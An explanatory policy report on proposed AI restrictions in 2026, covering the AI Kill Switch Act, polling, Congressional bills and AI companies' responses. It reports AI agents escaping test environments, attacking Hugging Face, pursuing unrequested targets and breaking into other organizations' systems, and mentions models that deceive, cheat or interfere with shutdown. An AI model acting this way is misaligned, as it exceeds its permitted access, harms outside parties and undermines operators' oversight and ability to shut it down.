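Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. Developers of powerful AI currently have no legal duty to maintain a working way to intervene when a system behaves dangerously, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut a system down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. It applies only if all of these conditions are met:

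- The computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices.
- The company offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A company that used $300 million of computing power and earned $450 million from the result would be exempt. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill mostly to major developers. The compute threshold is set in dollars, so if cloud computing became half as expensive, developers could use twice as much before the bill applied. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year, which would give the department a chance to correct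 this.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend particular accounts. They would have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Most violations could cost up to $2 million a day, but violations of the emergency provisions, including defying an order, could cost up to $20 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could also go to court, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

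One criticism of such orders is that they come after the harm. The bill lets the Secretary issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it more broadly, saying it would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only among the things to consider when writing rules on how companies should be able to respond.

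Under the bill, an incident includes a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding an ability from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. The threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage applies only to a separate category of unintended conduct. The government could therefore act before a disaster if somebody noticed the early signs. But in July, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about a week after it had peaked, so even an immediate order would have been late.

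The July attack might not have qualified as an incident anyway, although the sponsors cite it as a reason for the bill. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the agents were taking a test. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment, but a court might disagree. The drafters could settle this by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

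In other respects, the definition may be too broad. An agent that deletes shared copies of code because it misunderstood "clean up old branches" has arguably pursued a goal that its operator did not intend. If every such mistake counts, companies would have to report so many that the department could easily overlook the serious ones. Adding a minimum level of seriousness to that part of the definition would help, as long as it didn't require the damage to have happened already.

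A working switch may also be difficult to build, as TechTarget notes. Stopping a model prevents an agent from making new decisions, but a script that the agent has already started on another computer will keep running. Customers may depend on the model, and if a hospital used it to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown could do more harm than the incident that prompted it. The bill directs the Secretary to consider this risk when writing the rules, along with milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an earlier version.

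The switch works only on computers that the company controls. The bill probably would not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights and offers no hosted service, and it also exempts anyone who provides a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how developers release their weights, and could try to cover more of these developers. But an order to the developer would not affect a copy on the ticket reseller's laptop.

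### Across borders

The AI Kill Switch Act does not limit its definition of a covered company to American ones, so a foreign developer that met the thresholds could face the same daily fines as OpenAI. The Secretary could also investigate abroad where applicable law allowed it. If the developer had US customers or bank accounts, the government could enforce the fines by taking money from those accounts or stopping American companies from doing business with it, but otherwise it would need another country's help to collect anything.

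The same is true of individuals. If the ticket reseller lived abroad and rented a server in a third country, the state could still make the ticket site cancel the order, and an American card company could refuse the payment. Searching the server or fining the reseller would depend on foreign authorities, who might be unwilling to help if their own law allowed the purchase, as it often could. Axios reports that in September 2026, the same week the Stop Rogue AI Act appeared, US officials were urging other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

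## Support among researchers, the public and legislators

The hands-off approach that US officials urged on the G20 has little support among American voters, but it is harder to tell which restriction they would prefer. Politicians and campaigners often cite support for one kind as support for another. For example, the Office of Rep. Lieu promoted the AI Kill Switch Act by saying that 86% of voters in a poll supported "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". In that poll, from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters were asked only whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question didn't mention how a shutdown would work, so the result doesn't show whether voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order one. Someone who wants an off switch may also oppose a ban, a license or an approval step for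 every large payment.

### Statements that researchers have signed

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about the dangers of advanced AI. Their statement proposed several "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered creating new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies.

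This is closer to an approval rule than to a ban, because a laboratory could still use an AI system to help build the next one if a person agreed and took part. But the words "able to" make the rule stricter than it first appears, because a laboratory would have to remove the ability or contain the system well enough to prevent its use, and OpenAI believed in July 2026 that its agents were contained.

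The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories at its launch. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. Its organizers gave examples of possible red lines, including self-replication without human authorization, but the call did not settle which ones to adopt, so someone concerned only about mass surveillance could also have signed it.

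The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the only one of the three that asks for a ban on development. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. It does not mention agents, so a person could sign it and still think that today's coding agents should work unsupervised.

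More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a fourth statement, Pacing the Frontier, in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They endorsed building the means to slow development but did not call for a slowdown. Some company employees, including people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have gone further and publicly backed the Sanders–Casar bill, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

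These signatures don't show what share of researchers agrees. Organizers choose whom to approach, supporters are more likely to sign, and nobody counts the people who read a statement and declined. The 1,300 signatures from company employees would represent 13% of a combined staff of 10,000, but less than 3% of a staff of 50,000. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement or worried about their jobs. Anyone could sign the Statement on Superintelligence online, so most of its more than 100,000 signatures are weak evidence of what experts think. Signatures are better evidence that a position is respectable, since a ban is hard to dismiss as a fringe idea when well-known AI scientists have asked for one.

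### Surveys of researchers

Survey results are more mixed, but none of the surveys described here asked researchers whether governments should ban fully autonomous agents, license them or require approval of their actions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the large survey closest to the question of limits on AI development. The survey, conducted in late 2023, drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals, about 15% of those invited. Asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

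These results suggest that many researchers would have opposed a ban, since people who want faster progress are unlikely to support one. But the question was about hopes, not laws, and someone can want progress to slow down yet think that governments would do more harm than good by enforcing it. The survey also predates the agents that prompted most of the current proposals.

A 15% response rate also leaves a lot of room for error. If 35% of respondents want slower progress, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 90%, depending on the views of those who did not reply. Neither extreme is plausible, but a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents could easily reverse a three-point lead.

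*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers directly about a ban on AI that has experiences of its own, such as feelings, rather than on fully autonomous agents. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Average rating | Researchers who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | −0.91 | 249 |
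| Developers should never build it | −0.70 | 243 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | −0.09 | 253 |
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 0.79 | 257 |

The researchers clearly opposed a ban and were about evenly balanced on regulation, but they wanted developers to adopt safeguards now. Campaigners for restrictions and their opponents could both accurately cite these results. The researchers might answer differently about agents, because an agent can break into a company's systems whether or not it feels anything. Even so, their answers suggest that support for safeguards does not necessarily mean support for legislation.

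*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading figures from AI companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample was small and the interviewers chose participants for their expertise, so the result does not show that 80% of all AI researchers share this concern.

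*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) collected 1,193 responses from software developers, a response rate of 14.9%, about where they wanted AI involved in their daily work and how much autonomy they would grant it. The answers are useful to a company setting its agents' defaults, but they are poor evidence of support for legal restrictions, because a developer who would never let an agent design a system may see no reason to forbid others from doing so.

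### How wording changes the polls

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Its poll is the most useful one for someone drafting a proposal because it asked the same people about several policies and varied the alternatives.

| What voters considered | For the restriction | Against it | Nearest kind of restriction |
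|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | Ban |
| The same kind of ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | Ban |
| "Don't build AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control" (paraphrased) | 82% | 8% | Ban with a condition |
| Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | License |
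| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | License, but weaker |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% | Oversight |

In this poll, 63% of voters supported a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory standards. Legislators on either side could therefore cite it. The 63% figure is more relevant if Congress would otherwise pass nothing, and the 21% figure is more relevant if a bill like the SAFE AI Act has a real chance of passing.

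The 82% figure is harder to reconcile with the 21%, because a rule against building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it is a kind of ban. Part of the difference may come from the rule's scope, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. The question format probably matters too, because the 82% agreed with a statement presented without a competing policy, and people answering polls tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. Voters choosing between a ban and standards could get much of what they wanted without a ban, because the standards included guardrails against AI evading human control.

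Voters responded similarly when asked about data centers. Support for banning a local data center was 57% when the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

Even the questions about review do not measure support for licensing very well, because voters can want the government to examine a model without wanting it to have the power to refuse permission. The institute also asked whether the government should formally review AI, as it does new drugs, or use a lighter touch, and 68% preferred formal review. This is closer to licensing because a drug company needs approval before it can sell a drug. But the question was about models, and people who want formal review of a leading laboratory's next model may not think a startup should need a license for its payroll agent.

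Party made little difference to most of these answers. Support for the off switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, and support for a formal review before release differed by two points. Age mattered more, with only 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferring required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. The poll used volunteers from online panels, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points may understate the uncertainty, but no plausible error would close a gap as wide as 66% to 21%.

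Other polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI but not which restrictions they prefer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a nationally representative survey, found that 65% of respondents, including majorities in both parties, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Some of this worry is unrelated to autonomy. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, which a rule on human approval would not address.

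The poll question closest to the issue of human approval of AI actions is about medicine. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how they would want their medical scans read if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a person. Of those asked, 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% only a human, and 3% only AI.

Most people want a person involved even where the machine is better, which suggests that they value human judgment for more than accuracy. Human reviewers added almost nothing to an automated check in the experiments, but a legislator could still defend an approval rule on the ground that people want someone to be answerable for a decision. However, a patient gets a second opinion without doing any of the work, while users of Claude Code have to answer approval requests themselves and often switch them off.

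### Bills in Congress

Congress has moved much more slowly than the polls might suggest. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The count includes bills on many AI subjects, so it does not show how many would restrict agents.

The table gives the position in early December for the bills that earlier sections describe. None of them is law.

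| Bill | Sponsors | Main restriction | Stage and latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban | Unveiled September 23 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Ban and licensing | Announced |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Licensing | Introduced December 3 |
| AI AGENT Act | Warner (D) | Vetting of providers | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others, two from each party | Registration and outside verification | Introduced July 23 |
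| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan (D) | Outside verification | Trahan still in talks with Obernolte in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government testing and standards | Outline November 19, discussion draft December 2 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Government testing | Introduced; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
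| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Shutdown | Introduced July 23 |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Standards for controlling agents | Introduced in September |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | Disclosure | Introduced |
| Annual defense bill, Senate draft | Armed Services Committee | Human judgment over weapons | Committee finished June 10; talks continued in December |
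| HALO Act | Schiff (D) | Limits on autonomous weapons | Proposed |
| Gillibrand's military AI bill | Gillibrand (D) | Approval by a senior official | Proposed |

Apart from the defense bill, the proposals with Republican sponsors rely on testing, disclosure, standards or a shutdown power. No Republican has sponsored or cosponsored either ban or the MONITOR Act's licensing system. This roughly matches the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters prefer standards to a ban, but Republican voters are more willing to restrict AI than the list of sponsors suggests.

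Weapons are an exception. The nuclear launch provision in the Senate committee's draft suggests that a ban can win support in both parties if it is narrow and the danger is obvious. No bill in the table would require a person to approve every consequential action by civilian agents.

The warnings from AI company employees in September led to a burst of activity in Congress but no votes. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kennedy, a Republican, planned a kill switch bill of his own. In the same article, Warner says of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The Hugging Face attack two months earlier had evidently not prompted Congress to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, according to Solender. Late in September,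 News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will take control of Congress in January as a result of the election. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any in the table that have not passed by then. This makes the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft more useful as starting points for 2027 than as bills for 2026. Solender reports that Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders.

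A change of majority does not remove the need for Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three leading proposals for frontier models with sponsors from both parties, and only one of its sponsors is a Republican. The parties may find it easier to agree on state law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that supporters of the July FRONTIER Act presented uniform national rules as a way to avoid a patchwork of state ones. All three leading proposals now leave stronger state laws in place. When the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released the SAFE AI Act outline, Maloy, the Republican sponsor, welcomed the fact that it let Utah set its own safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% of voters,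 and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

### The coalition letter and the Trump administration

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the AI legislation it was drafting. The groups ranged from Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media to the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They made three main requests:

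- The government, rather than AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models before companies use them internally or release them.
- Federal law should set a minimum and let states go further.

The letter does not ask for a ban, a license or human approval of agents' actions, so the 20 groups that signed it cannot all be counted as supporters of a ban. The groups called their requests a minimum, and some may want more. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, had already published the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Others seem content with less than a ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another signatory, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

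President Trump opposes international control of AI and has shown little interest in new domestic limits. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, and he described AI as a race the United States was winning. A week earlier, in a social media post that Solender quotes, he had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Any of the bills would risk a veto if it reached him in its present form.

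The administration is less hands-off than these speeches suggest, since it informally licenses new models. Trump could still object to a bill that put this practice into law, such as the MONITOR Act, because a statute would limit officials' freedom to decide case by case. His stated opposition to a treaty is also a serious obstacle to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would direct the State Department to pursue international agreements banning superintelligence.

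### The UK and EU parliaments

In Britain, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they include 15 former ministers and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. They also want Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The support crosses party lines, but the signatories make up only about 5% of the two houses, and their letter, like the researchers' statements, is not a representative survey of opinion.

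The bill they support would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, introduced it on September 8 under a procedure that lets a backbencher argue for a new law in a short speech. Few such bills pass without the government's help, and the government has said it does not support this one. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was set for November 13.

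Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published a separate proposal six days after the bill. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a new law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it. Sobel said that regulation should be proportionate and target the greatest risks. The committee's support for a regulator does not imply support for Sobel's ban.

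The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The vote is strong evidence of support for human oversight of high-risk systems, but not for barring autonomous agents, which the Act does not do. Parliament later agreed to amendments that postponed the Act's oversight duties. It had gone further on weapons in 2018, when it called for an international ban on those that can attack without meaningful human control.

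## How AI companies and business groups have responded

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the leaders of four of the biggest AI companies each said that AI development should slow down. They endorsed slower improvement of the models that agents run on but did not propose limits on how much an agent may do without human involvement. OpenAI launched a more autonomous agent the same month.

### The call to slow down

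Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first to respond. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI systems have been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. This forecast goes far beyond the limited damage that the July agents did.

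Amodei proposes three measures:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
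- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent possible.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Three AI executives gave brief endorsements. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who heads the company formerly called xAI, as writing "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said that the details "need working through". Altman made the clearest commitment. ABC News reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI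 would have them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

Amodei writes that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. Current models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, so researchers could use the extra time to study them.

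How much time American companies would gain by slowing down depends partly on China. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, but he also says democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If that lead is six months, American companies could gain six months on their own, and any further time would depend on an agreement with Beijing.

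A slower pace would affect agents only indirectly, because a company could wait a year before improving its model and meanwhile sell a fully autonomous agent built on the existing one. Embedded evaluators would more directly address the problem of agents inside a laboratory. An outsider with access to the logs might have traced the July attack to OpenAI's agents sooner than the company did. But the evaluators would only check and report, and the proposal doesn't give them the power to stop a test.

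### The UN appeal and the White House accord

On September 23, Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

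Amodei had already ranked such agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because inspectors can count missile silos, but two laboratories can describe the same automated research very differently.

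The United States and China were not persuaded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models, which are the hardest for any authority to recall.

Six days later, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy leading models. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have independent board members oversee all three.

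One line of the accord concerns agents' behavior, saying that companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all signatories, have had such incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta has disclosed one incident.

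Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, so a developer whose agent broke into a hospital would break only its promise and any existing laws that apply. The text leaves open the possibility that laws might eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

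### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology and was the White House AI czar until March, replied to the September 12 statements the same night. He wrote that the companies could slow down without waiting for the government if they wanted to, and that if they didn't slow down, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

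*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Sacks objected to two requests in particular. The first was relief from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI jointly held back their next models for three months, customers could complain that they had agreed to restrict supply. Sacks accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". The second request was for an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks thinks lawsuits and market pressure already give companies enough reason to be careful.

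The antitrust objection has some force, since Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without an exemption. Relying on liability is more doubtful. From December 9, the EU will apply strict liability to software, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. But those rules compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them. Lawsuits would also do little about the kind of disaster Amodei describes, because a developer can't pay more in damages than it owns.

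Some critics who favor regulation are just as suspicious of the companies. Noah (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, such as the Sanders–Casar bill.

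Companies' motives help predict which rules they will support, but don't settle whether Amodei is right about the danger. A limit on the pace of development binds every competitor at once and leaves current products alone, while mandatory approval of purchases would bind OpenAI's shopping agent this month. Unsurprisingly, the companies have asked for a limit on pace and not for mandatory approval.

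AI companies, executives and investors have funded political groups with different positions on AI regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI regulation. Brockman later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Both groups campaign on AI policy in general, so the donations don't show what the donors think about approval rules for agents.

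### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which relied on licensed verifiers and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

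Anthropic's draft also requires outside evaluators to assess models and company practices for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". A developer that disliked a strict evaluator could hire a more lenient one.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case of its own, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The July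 intrusion peaked within three days, so a similar attack could be over before a court had read the petition.

Like the July FRONTIER text, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft might therefore make a dangerous model harder to block than it is today. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

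Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, since the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. Lawmakers could address that concern and still allow fast action, for example by letting the department suspend a model immediately but requiring a court hearing within a week, where a judge would weigh the harms on both sides.

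Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security and ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research, both of which matter more for agents than most of the FRONTIER Act does. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

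The October draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own essays. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for required testing and a power to block releases. The draft contains both, but they would be much weaker than the essay suggests, because evaluators would certify themselves and the route through the courts would be slow.

### Companies outside the laboratories

Some companies support rules for agents because they sell products that help others comply. Axios reports that Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox back the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would lead to standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents on a network. Palo Alto Networks sells security software and Infoblox sells tools for managing and protecting networks, so both could gain customers if federal contractors had to keep an inventory of their agents. The companies' interest is not a reason to reject the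 standards, but the government should make sure that a small contractor can meet them without buying a particular company's product.

Companies such as Amazon and United Airlines have themselves blocked or restricted outside agents, going further than any law. These companies do not object to autonomy itself. Amazon wants control over who uses its site, and its terms apply to an outside agent even if the user approves every purchase. A rule against unsupervised purchases would therefore give Amazon little of what it wants.

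Business groups have mostly criticized particular bills. NetChoice objected to the FRONTIER Act's audits, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, issued a statement against the Sanders–Casar bill.

Investors seem to have tolerated caution so far. In its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

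The 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face is still the clearest case against full autonomy from inside the industry. They wrote as researchers, and the paper does not bind their employer. The statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis do not reject full autonomy or promise that a person will always approve an agent's consequential actions.

### What has changed since September

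Anthropic has done the most to act on its own proposals. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

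Anthropic's new "speed limit" is the first of these commitments to restrict what agents may do. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026).

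A 90-day wait would slow development much more than a 14-day wait. Suppose a company takes 75 days to produce a new model, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and must put each model to work before it can start building the next. It would produce about 4.9 models a year with no wait, 4.1 with a 14-day wait, and between 2.2 and 2.7 with the wait Amodei proposes for the law. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep using the previous model for research during the wait.

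A legal version would also have to define "improve", since an engineer might ask the new model to fix one error in the training software or have a thousand agents redesign it. The wait covers only AI research, so a customer could still leave the model running overnight with access to a payroll on the day it comes out.

Accounts differ on what else Anthropic has stopped. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) says the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. A delay in pretraining would not by itself stop Anthropic from releasing a model it had already trained.

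Anthropic is delaying its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", and moving more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This partly answers Sacks' dare, since Anthropic acted without a law or an antitrust exemption. The delay may have done the company little financial harm, though, as Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, which is a smaller commitment than a delay.

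Over the same months, the two companies' products moved toward less supervision.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Effect on agents' autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic made software, rather than the user, the default check on Claude Code's actions for individual and team plans | More |
| September 12 | Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis called for or endorsed a slower pace | None |
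| September 29 | Six companies signed the White House accord | None directly, though models should not hack other systems |
| September 29 | OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working while the user is away | More |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced the 14-day wait | Less, for one kind of work |
| December 2 | OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month | The same, but for many more users |

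OpenAI launched Dots 17 days after Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier AI development. Basu adds that, while Altman was speaking at the launch event, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

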